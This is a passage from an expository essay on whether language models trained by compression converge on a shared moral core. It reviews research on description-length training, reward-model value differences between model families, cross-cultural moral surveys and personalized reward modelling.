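Condensation has its own agreement theorem, which includes the one for natural latents as a special case. Roughly, if two models both describe the observables perfectly in this sense, each latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the latents that cover larger sets containing the same observables. But a perfect description again requires each observable to determine, by itself, every latent that affects it. Each author would have to write enough to reveal the views of the whole faction, the whole tradition and everyone else. Very few do, so real models would agree only approximately at best.

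### Why a trained network may miss the shortest code

Nothing so far guarantees that training finds the shortest code, partly because ordinary training reduces only the data part of the description length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that common penalties on the size or number of parameters are a poor substitute for counting the bits needed to describe the model, since a network could in principle encode a whole corpus in the digits of a single parameter.

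In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied a simple artificial language for which they already knew a network that gets every string right. That network was an optimum when they used description length as the training objective, but not when they used the usual objectives, even with the standard methods for discouraging complicated solutions.

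But a better objective doesn't help if training can't reach the solution. Shaw and colleagues trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. They also built a solution by hand for comparison.

| Starting point | Objective | Length of the model | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
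|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random parameters | Description length | 2,800,000 bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Parameters set by hand | Description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The short solution existed, and the objective in the second row favoured it, but training from random parameters produced a description more than 3,000 times as long. The resulting network answered every training string correctly but did little better than guessing on longer ones, so its training accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

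Limited capacity is another obstacle. Shaw and colleagues prove that certain description-length objectives for Transformers approach the best possible compression as the networks grow, but any real network is finite and may not have room for everything the shortest code contains. Small camps are the most likely to be left out. Suppose three authors in a million reverse the majority's answer to the same 300 questions. Each of them agrees with the majority template on only 66% of questions, so encoding each one's answers takes about 925 bits instead of 469. A list of their reversals would save more than 1,300 bits in total. The list itself takes about 880 bits, plus some 20 bits per author to mark who belongs to the camp, so the shortest code includes it. But the net saving is only a few hundred bits out of 469 million, and a network with limited room would reduce its loss much more by storing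 something else.

Networks may also store the same concept many times. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. A network might, for example, do arithmetic with one mechanism in calculus problems and another in physics problems. The paper compares small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished pictures. Both kinds produced the same output, but the bred networks built each picture from a few regular, reusable patterns, while the trained ones used a disorderly patchwork.

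In a moral version of this, a network could learn from one set of texts that lying is wrong in business and from another that lying is wrong in marriage, without connecting the two. Kumar and colleagues base their position paper on toy networks and leave open how far it applies to language models. Fine-tuning one model on insecure code and on bad medical advice moved it in nearly unrelated directions, which is at least compatible with the idea.

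Sometimes a network learns the general rule long after it has learned to solve its training problems. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small Transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic with finitely many problems. It solved practically all of its training problems within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the remaining problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps. It solved nearly all of those only after about 79,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The regular internal patterns behind the rule had been forming gradually during the delay.

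Sheppard and colleagues then added a second network that learned to compress the first one's activations, and rewarded the first for making them easy to compress. The typical run found the general rule about 12 times sooner. This suggests that direct pressure toward compact representations produces shared rules, and that ordinary training applies only weak pressure of this kind. It is not known whether a language model ever gets from local moral rules to general ones, or how long that would take.

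### Whether different models reach the same core

The natural latents theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Real models' predictions only come close to matching, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that close predictions don't guarantee similar internal vectors. They consider models that, like language models, choose an output by comparing an internal vector for the input with a vector for each possible output. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, each model's vectors are a linear transformation of the other's, but this need not hold if the probabilities differ even slightly.

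Their proof shuffles the output vectors, so that the vector for "cruel" might lie next to the one for "harsh" in one model and next to the one for "generous" in another. As long as every input's vector points strongly toward the vector for the right word, both models assign that word a probability close to 1, and the different layouts hardly affect their predictions. The construction depends on this near-certainty, so it may matter less for text, where several continuations are usually plausible and their relative probabilities reveal more about the layout. In experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues also found that wider networks had more similar vectors, which gives some hope that large models do too.

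There is direct evidence that models from different companies differ in their values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. A reward model scores possible answers by how much people would like them. Developers make one by training an existing language model on human preferences between answers, then use its scores in post-training. In the study, each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

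Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma group were about communion and none were about agency, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama group. The pattern reversed on prompts about the worst thing. Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion words in the base models, before any post-training, when they compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to them.

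They also compared post-trained Llama and Gemma models of different sizes in 21 pairings. In every pairing, the Llama model leaned more toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love", and the gap generally widened as the models grew. If larger models were converging on one ranking of values, we would expect the gap to narrow. However, larger models may simply put more probability on their most likely word, which could widen the gap because the measure gives more weight to high-probability words.

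Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on the same human preference data with the same settings, which brought the two closer together. The gap narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. More data shrank it further, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that much training.

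These results rule out the simplest version of the common-ethic view, in which every large model ends up with the same values in the same order. They don't refute the uniqueness theorem, because Google and Meta each chose their own training text, and the theorem doesn't cover models trained on different data. The disagreement is also about priorities. Nearly everyone approves of both love and freedom, and two models that rank them differently could still store the same verdict on each.

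A different kind of measurement finds more agreement. Liu (2026), in *May Research Note*, trained models to follow single rules of conduct and checked how this affected their adherence to other rules. There were nine rules, including bans on white lies, on stereotypes and on exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. For training on rule i and testing on rule j, the effect was

M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(∅, j)) / (1 − a(∅, j)),

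where a(i, j) is how often the trained model put rule j ahead of a competing value, and a(∅, j) is how often the original model did. If training against white lies raised a model's avoidance of stereotypes from 40% to 70%, for example, the effect would be 0.5, half of the possible improvement.

Nine rules give 72 such effects between different rules. Liu found a rank correlation of about 0.63 between the effects in Olmo-2-7B and those in Tulu-3.1-8B, which has a Llama base. Repeating the procedure on the same model with different splits of the data gave about 0.8, so noise alone would keep the correlation well below 1. The effects also correlated significantly with those in a Qwen model and a larger Olmo model, though the correlation between the small Olmo and Qwen models was noticeably weaker.

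Liu then computed a direction in activation space for each of 20 values. The values came from the initial statements written by the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which members of the public voted on principles for an AI system. The pattern of similarities between the directions was much the same in Olmo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In a two-dimensional plot for the Olmo model, values about doing good formed one cluster and values about avoiding harm formed another. A further axis seemed to separate values for individual conversations, such as not claiming to be human, from values for society, such as justice.

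This evidence is weaker than the correlation makes it seem. The 72 effects come from only nine rules, so they aren't independent. Most of the models are small, and Olmo and Tulu went through similar post-training, which could have produced some of the agreement. The rules are also about how an assistant should behave, a narrow part of what authors write about.

Still, the two studies are compatible if models agree more about how values relate to one another than about which values come first. Christian and colleagues measured which values a model ranks highest and found differences between families that persisted through much further training. Liu found that the patterns in which values change together were similar across families. This is roughly what the map view predicts, since two models could learn the same relations among values from different collections of authors and still differ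 in their default priorities. A cleaner test would train several networks on exactly the same text from different random starting points. If their rankings of love and freedom still differed, the data could not explain the difference, and this would be stronger evidence against the idea that compression leads to one core.

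## How much of a person's outlook the shared core predicts

An author's outlook is a small variation on the shared core if the core alone predicts most of the author's judgments. Researchers can measure this by predicting the judgments first from the core alone, then from the core and information about the author, and comparing how often each set of predictions is right.

How much of a person's outlook the shared core predicts depends heavily on the questions asked. In the earlier example, two equally large camps give opposite answers to 300 of 1,000 questions, and each author follows their camp 90% of the time.

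| Questions in the test | Correct without knowing the camp | Correct knowing the camp |
|---|---|---|
| The 700 agreed questions | 90% | 90% |
| All 1,000 questions | 78% | 90% |
| The 300 contested questions | 50% | 90% |

Knowing an author's camp adds nothing in the first row and 40 percentage points in the last, although both rows cover the same authors. A researcher will probably conclude that outlooks are small variations on a shared core after asking about theft and betrayal, but not after asking about abortion. Studies of real people have asked both kinds of question.

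### Values that most societies share

The broadest evidence of agreement comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting others' property. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from every region of the world and collected 3,460 relevant paragraphs. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviors as morally good or bad.

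The behavior was considered good in 961 of the 962 observations. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One anthropologist reported that they admired people who stole openly, because it showed that they weren't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk, respecting property was considered good.

The records don't cover every value in every society. Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, helping relatives in 47, bravery in 32, and dividing disputed resources in only 9. Much of this variation probably reflects what anthropologists chose to write down, since societies with more paragraphs also yielded more of the seven values. The coding rules also made positive results easy to get. The phrase "family loyalty" alone counted as evidence of approval, and a writer who disapproved of favoring relatives would probably have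 called it something else.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using software to search the descriptions for words associated with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people get their food. The software's results agreed well enough with the earlier hand-coding to validate the method, though counting words is a cruder way than reading to tell which behavior is described as good.

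Approval is a weak form of agreement. Curry and colleagues could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values conflicted. Their impression from the reading was that societies ranked the same values differently, disagreeing over whether family came before the group and whether the duty of revenge came before keeping the peace. Nearly every society respected property, but societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can both believe in respecting property, so knowing that they share this value doesn't help predict what either will write about slavery.

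The evidence also describes societies, not individual authors. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' article, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentioned utilitarian friends who argue that kinship has no special moral weight, and anarchists who would reject deference to superiors. He also pointed out that people moralize about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have little obvious connection to cooperation. He asked why people regard cooperation as moral instead of just liking it, as they like ice cream. We can't answer that question by observing that a society approves of sharing, so the anthropological evidence is compatible with a core of general evaluation.

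Rankings of values are more informative than approval, because most people call most values at least somewhat important. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how samples from many nations rank the values in Schwartz's circle. They found a common order, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. They also found that the rankings in 83% of the samples correlated at 0.80 or higher with this order.

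A correlation of 0.80 still leaves room for serious disagreement. A society that swapped the first and fifth of the ten values in the common order would still have a rank correlation of 0.81 with that order. The rankings are also averages, which hide differences within a sample. If half the people in every country ranked tradition first and the other half ranked it last, tradition would average out to the middle in every country, and the countries would agree perfectly on its rank. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review by Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), similarly concludes that several moral concerns are plausibly universal but that societies differ substantially in which ones they promote.

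### Acts that divide countries

Agreement extends beyond abstract values to judgments about particular acts. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' article lists an older survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general consensus about how far people should tolerate particular antisocial acts and how severely the state should punish them.

People also agree on how some harms compare. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* examined Russian and Western participants and found three principles that held for men and women and different age groups. Participants judged it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a foreseen side effect, worse to harm them by acting than by failing to act, and worse to harm them through physical contact than without it. Gender, age and culture explained some of the remaining variation.

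*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Preferences followed the same qualitative pattern in every country, but their strength varied substantially.

Two people can share such a pattern and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose one person rates the acceptability of killing as a means at 3 out of 10 and killing as a side effect at 4, while another rates them at 6 and 7. Both consider killing as a means worse. But if 5 is the lowest acceptable score, the first person rejects both acts and the second accepts both. A core that contained only the comparison would predict which act each person considers worse, but not whether they would allow it.

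International surveys measure moral verdicts directly. In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, conducted mainly between 2017 and 2020, people rated how justifiable they considered 19 acts, including bribery, divorce, abortion and euthanasia. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, people in 39 countries said whether each of eight acts was morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. Some answers differ widely between countries. Nearly everyone Pew surveyed in Ghana called homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with fewer than one in ten in Germany.

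Such divisions can exist among people with almost the same values. Suppose Ingrid and Tomas both judge an act by adding up its scores for care and tradition. Ingrid weights care at 0.55 and tradition at 0.45, and Tomas does the reverse.

| Act | Care | Tradition | Ingrid's verdict | Tomas's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing a sick parent | +1 | +1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Abandoning a child | −1 | −1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
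| Leaving an unhappy marriage | +1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The weights of the two outlooks, treated as vectors, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The outlooks give identical verdicts whenever care and tradition support the same one, but opposite verdicts on the divorce.

This shows that the word "small" in step 4 of the argument from compression is ambiguous. Tomas's outlook is a small variation in the sense that a model which has stored the two values can describe him with one extra number. It isn't small in the sense that the core predicts his verdicts, since his verdicts on divorce depend entirely on that number. Compression rewards a model only for making descriptions short, but the core would also have to predict people's verdicts to represent everyone's outlook.

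### How well models reproduce national differences

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models' outputs reflect what people in different countries think about moral questions. For each country and act, they took a sentence such as "In Egypt, drinking alcohol is always justifiable", replaced "always" with "never", and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two versions. They repeated this with other pairs of moral terms and correlated the scores with the average survey answers. These probabilities aren't available for OpenAI's newer chat models, so the researchers asked those models for a numerical rating instead.

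| Model | Correlation with World Values Survey | Correlation with Pew survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |

A model could get the better correlations in the table without capturing any differences between countries. Suppose that two countries both rate theft at −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, while one rates divorce at 0.5 and the other at −0.1. A model that gave −0.9 for theft and 0.2 for divorce in both countries would have a correlation of 0.93 with the survey, because it rates theft as worse than divorce. The correlations in the table pool all countries and acts in this way. Mohammadi and colleagues also calculated correlations within each country, but a model can score well on those too by predicting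 which acts people generally condemn. A better test would check, for each act, whether the model ranks the countries correctly.

The error analysis is also hard to interpret. On average, the models' scores were furthest from the survey results on political violence, suicide and stealing, and much closer on divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty. It would be surprising if models knew more about divisive acts than about theft, so the gap may instead come from the scale. A model that answered 0 to everything would be off by 0.9 on an act that a country rates at −0.9, but by only 0.1 on an act rated at 0.1. Models that avoid extreme scores will therefore do worst on the acts that people condemn most.

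All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. The negative results for Llama 2 70B may be due more to the prompts than to what the model had learned, since a model of that size seems unlikely to have learned the reverse of human morality.

### Low-rank reward models

National averages can't show how far one person departs from a shared core. The largest datasets of individual preferences are the comparisons of chatbot replies that developers use to train reward models. An ordinary reward model gives each reply one score for everybody, so it treats disagreement between people as noise.

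Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe a way to give each person a separate score without training a separate model. LoRe stands for low-rank reward modeling. It learns a small number B of scoring functions that everyone shares, called a basis, and a set of personal weights. Person i's score for a reply y to a prompt x is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y),

where the functions R are the same for everyone and the weights w belong to one person. One function might reward brevity and another warmth, although nobody labels them in advance. The probability that person i prefers reply y to reply y′ is σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′)), where σ again turns any number into a probability.

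The idea comes from systems that recommend films. A table of how much 1,000 people like each of 10,000 replies has 10 million entries, but each person has judged only a few replies. If five basis functions are enough, the model needs five numbers for each reply and five weights for each person, which is 55,000 numbers instead of 10 million. "Low-rank" means that a table can be built from a few basis functions in this way. There are too many possible replies to list, so Bose and colleagues calculate the basis functions from a neural network's internal vector for each reply. For a new person, they keep the basis functions fixed and estimate only that person's weights from a handful of choices.

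In LoRe, the basis serves as the shared core. LoRe requires each person's weights on the basis functions to be zero or more and add up to 1. Nobody can have a negative weight on brevity, so the model can fit a person who dislikes short replies only if the basis also contains a function that rewards length.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted the choices of new people better than earlier methods. However, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with the LoRe paper. The code presented the preferred reply as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list in programming notation, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred reply by its formatting, without learning anyone's preferences. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the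 same way, LoRe's accuracy on new choices fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the ordinary reward model it was built on. They report tracing the discrepancy to this error through correspondence with LoRe's developers. The original accuracy figures are therefore not evidence that personal weights help.

### Separating the population from the individual

Even a correct version of LoRe would leave it unclear how much people share, because each person's weights mix common preferences with personal ones. Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, separates them. It writes the weights of person u as

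w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where the population term w̄ is the same for everyone and the individual term δ_u belongs to one person. The score is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u),

where e(x, y) is the vector of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for the reply, and V contains the basis directions. Weights can be negative, so one person can like exactly what another dislikes. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a model of the population alone, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the individual terms contribute.

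Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to two collections of real choices. PRISM has feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and many of their conversations concern values. Community Alignment covers 15,000 people in five countries, and the study included 200 English-language users from it, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Random guessing would predict about half of the choices correctly.

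On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64% of new choices correctly, and Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%. Setting all the individual terms to zero changed the accuracy by −0.0007, or less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is well within the variation between runs. So the whole gain of three points came from the population term. (LoRe, with the formatting error fixed, did three points worse than the existing reward model. It fitted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, a sign that it had memorized them.)

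The method penalizes large individual terms, which could have suppressed real differences between people, but removing the penalty didn't help, and neither did restricting the analysis to people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

The population term also worked for people it had never seen. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to 140 users, then tried to adapt it to 60 others using a small number of their choices:

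| Choices used to adapt to each new person | Existing reward model | Population term alone | With an individual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adding a term for the individual made predictions slightly worse on average, especially when it was fitted to only five of the person's choices. With so little data, the term mostly fits noise.

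To test whether their method could detect personal differences, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with known and often opposite tastes, such as for or against confident replies. A direction fitted to everybody predicted 52% of these users' choices, and a direction fitted to the individual predicted 91%. They also took the real PRISM replies, replaced people's preferences along one direction with an artificial preference, and gave two groups opposite versions of it. The model's accuracy was 54% without the artificial preference and 83% with it. The method can therefore detect individual differences that are strong and lie along directions in the reward model's vectors, with as few as 15 comparisons per person.

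### Whether people share one core

A defender of the common-ethic view could read these results as strong support. People from many countries compared replies, often about values, and once the model had learned what their choices had in common, knowing who was choosing did not improve its predictions. If moral outlooks work the same way, the differences between them are small.

However, the population term leaves most of the uncertainty. A predictor that is right 67% of the time, and equally confident each time, still needs about 0.91 bits to encode each choice, so knowing the population's preferences reduces the bits needed by only about 9%.

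In the third of choices that the population term fails to predict, people may be choosing almost at random between replies they find equally good, or they may have stable preferences that the method misses. Asking people the same question twice would help distinguish these possibilities. If each choice matches the person's real preference only 67% of the time, the two answers will agree about 56% of the time, and no method could predict the choices better than the population term does. If the two answers agree 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy is about 95%, which leaves 28 points to explain. Eldagla and colleagues don't estimate this maximum.

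An average can also hide differences that appear in only a few cases, and those could be the cases that matter to someone interested in moral disagreement. Ingrid and Tomas disagree only when care and tradition conflict. Suppose 1% of comparisons involve such a conflict, and individual terms raise accuracy on those from 50% to 60%. Overall accuracy would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to detect against the variation between runs.

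The choices are also not moral verdicts, since someone may prefer a reply about abortion because it is clearer, even if they agree with the one they rejected. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write contrasting replies for eleven concepts, used them to obtain a direction for each concept, and compared these with the population direction. The population direction was most similar to the directions for confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Its similarity to the directions for "values" and "safety" was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that the common preference is mostly about how a good answer reads, which fits the view that the core is general evaluation better than the view that it is a common ethic.

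That comparison is rough. The largest similarity was only about 0.08, and the concept directions are unreliable. When a different language model wrote the contrasting replies, the new direction for repetition pointed partly the opposite way from the old one. The directions for "values" and "safety" were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, so neither can be a precise measure of moral content.

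The population term also transfers poorly between datasets. On Community Alignment, the direction fitted to PRISM predicted 60% of choices, compared with 64% for the existing reward model and 71% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The term therefore depends partly on whose choices a researcher collects and which replies those people see. Its predictions are more stable within a single dataset. When Eldagla and colleagues split the Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but each predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did.

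Finally, the method gives each person one fixed direction for all prompts, so it can miss preferences that depend on the topic. Someone may consistently want short answers about cooking and long ones about grief, but a single weight on length would average the two and show no preference. The reward model that supplies the vectors was also trained without distinguishing between people, so it may have discarded some of the features on which people differ. The artificial preferences don't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues planted them along directions that the vectors already contained.

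### Evidence for useful personal structure

Some evidence suggests that this last problem matters. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) independently proposed the same kind of model as LoRe, with shared features and personal weights. They trained the features on data that recorded who had made each choice. For comparison, they also fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, which had been trained without that information. This version did no better than making the same prediction for everybody. Features learned from pooled data apparently didn't capture how the users differed, and Eldagla and colleagues' method relies on such features.

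Barreto and colleagues predicted about 70% of a new user's choices from ten examples, using features trained to distinguish users. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in their prompts.

But the users were artificial. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 properties of a reply, such as its length and the number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each one. That allows 2¹³, or 8,192, users, many of whom disagree about nearly everything. The experiment shows that a model can learn personal tastes quickly when they are strong, consistent and built from a short list of properties. Eldagla and colleagues found much the same with their own artificial users, but real people may not have tastes like that.

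Barreto and colleagues came closer to real preferences by using existing reward models as stand-ins for people, eight on one dataset and ten on another. They trained on all but one, then predicted the choices of the one left out after seeing 50 examples. Personal weights usually did as well as or significantly better than the alternatives. However, they had first removed every comparison on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority. Keeping only contested questions makes it more useful to know who is choosing, as in the example of the two camps. Each reward model also reflects the average of many people's choices, and Barreto and colleagues expect real individuals to differ more. That is plausible, but reward models could also differ because of how their developers trained them.

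They also prove that their bound on the error falls to zero as the number of people grows, but not if the number of people stays fixed, however many choices each person makes. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a newly sampled person. This suggests that a corpus with millions of authors is well suited to learning what people share. Estimating an individual term requires more choices from each person, because a single choice reveals almost nothing about the person who made it.

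In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) examines when personal weights can work. Kang calls the evidence mixed, since some studies report gains from personalization and others find that a single model for everyone does as well or better. Kang assumes that each person's score is a weighted sum of shared features, and proves that fast learning then requires a diverse population. Together, people's weights must cover every direction in the features that could change which reply is best for someone.

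When people in the training data disagree about how much each value matters, a model can learn what the shared features are. If everyone instead gives kindness and honesty equal weight, their choices depend only on the sum of the two. A model can then predict all of these people perfectly without separating kindness from honesty, but it can't predict a newcomer who cares only about honesty.

If Kang's condition holds, the total loss from recommending the wrong replies stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds for any method in a broad class. Simulations with ten artificial users behaved as the first result predicts. These theorems show what personalization would need to work, but they can't show that real people's preferences meet the condition.

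Kang's condition may well hold for some populations and questions but not others, as the earlier contrast between members of Congress and ordinary Chilean adults suggests. Nobody has yet fitted separate population and individual terms to the moral verdicts of a large and varied group of authors, so there is no comparable figure for moral outlooks.

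## Whether the shared core takes sides where people disagree

In the earlier example, two moral camps agree on 700 questions and give opposite answers to 300. The shortest code stores one camp's template and a list of the questions on which the other camp's answers are reversed. Because the same list converts either template into the other, the code takes 1,880 bits whichever camp's template it stores.

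This is still true if the camps are unequal. If 80% of authors belong to the first camp, recording an author's camp takes about 0.72 bits on average instead of one, because the coder can give the larger camp a shorter label. The saving is the same whichever template serves as the base. So the pressure to compress leads a model to store a verdict on each of the 700 agreed questions, but doesn't favor either verdict on the other 300.

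A network could store the first camp's template in full and the second camp's outlook as a list of exceptions without siding with the first camp. Similarly, a weather database that stores temperatures in Celsius and converts them to Fahrenheit on request does not favor Celsius.

The choice of base does affect the length if one camp's answers follow from a simple principle. Suppose a 50-bit principle generates all 1,000 of the first camp's answers. Storing the principle and the list of reversals takes about 930 bits, while storing the second camp's answers first and then adding the principle takes about 1,050. The shorter code therefore starts from the first camp, which may well be the minority. For example, strict vegans condemn killing any animal for food, while most people condemn killing some species and accept killing others. Storing the vegan rule and a list of the majority's exceptions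 could therefore take fewer bits than starting from the majority's verdicts. A network that did this would still predict meat-eaters' verdicts as accurately as before and would be no more likely to produce the vegan verdict.

### When the author is unknown

A model often has to predict a verdict before the text reveals much about the author. Suppose the larger camp has 80% of the authors and answers yes to a contested question. Since authors follow their camp 90% of the time, the best prediction gives yes a probability of

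0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

This is a correct forecast about an unknown author. But a user who always takes the model's most probable answer will get the larger camp's verdict on all 300 contested questions. The same would happen if the larger camp had only 51% of the authors, although the probability of yes would be 0.508. The rule for choosing an answer favors the larger camp, even though the model's probabilities describe both camps accurately.

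Limited capacity can make the model itself lean toward the majority. Suppose a network has room for one template but not for the list of reversals. It needs about 605 bits per author if it stores the larger camp's template, compared with about 871 if it stores the smaller camp's, so training will favor the larger camp's answers. Without the list, the network also can't distinguish contested questions from agreed ones, so it gives the larger camp's answer a probability of about 85% on every question. The true figures are 90% for the agreed questions and 74% for the contested ones. The network's answers to all 1,000 questions therefore look equally firm, even though a fifth of the authors reject 300 of them.

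A large network is unlikely to leave out a camp of that size, because the list takes only 880 bits and saves about 135 bits for every author. It is most likely to lose the smallest minorities, such as the earlier camp of three authors in a million, and groups that write little. The base models that shrank the differences between groups of Americans to about 70% of their real size may have lost some minority opinion this way, though other explanations are possible.

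### Four meanings of consensus

People who hope that a model contains humanity's consensus may mean the average of everyone's verdicts, the majority's verdict, the verdicts that all outlooks share (their intersection), or the verdicts that people would accept after reflection. The table shows how the first three can differ. Five authors rate three acts from −10 (clearly wrong) to 10 (clearly acceptable).

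| Act | Ines | Joel | Kara | Luis | Mona | Average | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a stranger for fun | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | wrong | wrong |
| Eating meat | 2 | 2 | 2 | −9 | −9 | −2.4 | acceptable | none |
| Telling a white lie | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 2.2 | acceptable | none |

Eating meat comes out as wrong on average because Luis and Mona feel strongly about it, but the majority finds it acceptable, and the intersection contains no verdict on it. Each measure has a familiar weakness. The average gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale, the majority view does not reflect how strongly people feel, and a single dissenter can remove a verdict from the intersection.

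A model that predicts all five authors well can be used to work out any of the first three. A researcher could have it predict each author's ratings, then average them, count them or check whether they are unanimous. But training rewards only the predictions, so someone still has to choose which calculation to do, and the answer on eating meat depends on that choice.

The fourth kind of consensus is different because the training text doesn't record it. Suppose Mona would drop her objection to white lies if she thought about it for a month, but she never gives it that much thought. She condemns white lies whenever she writes about them, so a model that predicted her reflective view instead of her actual one would have a higher loss.

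Some authors do change their minds and write about it, so a model can learn which arguments tend to persuade people. That helps it predict what people write after the amount of reflection they actually do, which may be very little. Prompting the model with "After years of careful thought, everyone finally agreed that" doesn't show what people would agree on after more reflection, because training rewards the model for guessing how the author of such a sentence would finish it, and most authors would probably finish it with their own opinion. People also might not converge even after sustained debate, as Jackson allows, in which case there would be no agreement to predict.

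### Testing for a single answer key

Anthropologists have a test for whether a group of people shares one set of answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to learn what a community believes from people who know its culture to different degrees, without knowing the right answers in advance. Their method, now called cultural consensus theory, makes three assumptions:

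- A single answer key applies to everyone.
- People answer independently of one another, so they agree only because they know the same key.
- Each person has a fixed competence D, the probability of knowing the answer to any given question. People who don't know an answer guess.

On yes/no questions, persons i and j then give the same answer with probability

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2,

so that 2M − 1 = DᵢDⱼ. Agreement between two people therefore reveals the product of their competences. Suppose three people match on 70%, 74% and 65% of questions, which gives products of 0.40 for the first and second person, 0.48 for the first and third, and 0.30 for the second and third. The only competences that fit are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Once the researchers have these estimates, they can reconstruct the answer key by giving more weight to the more competent people.

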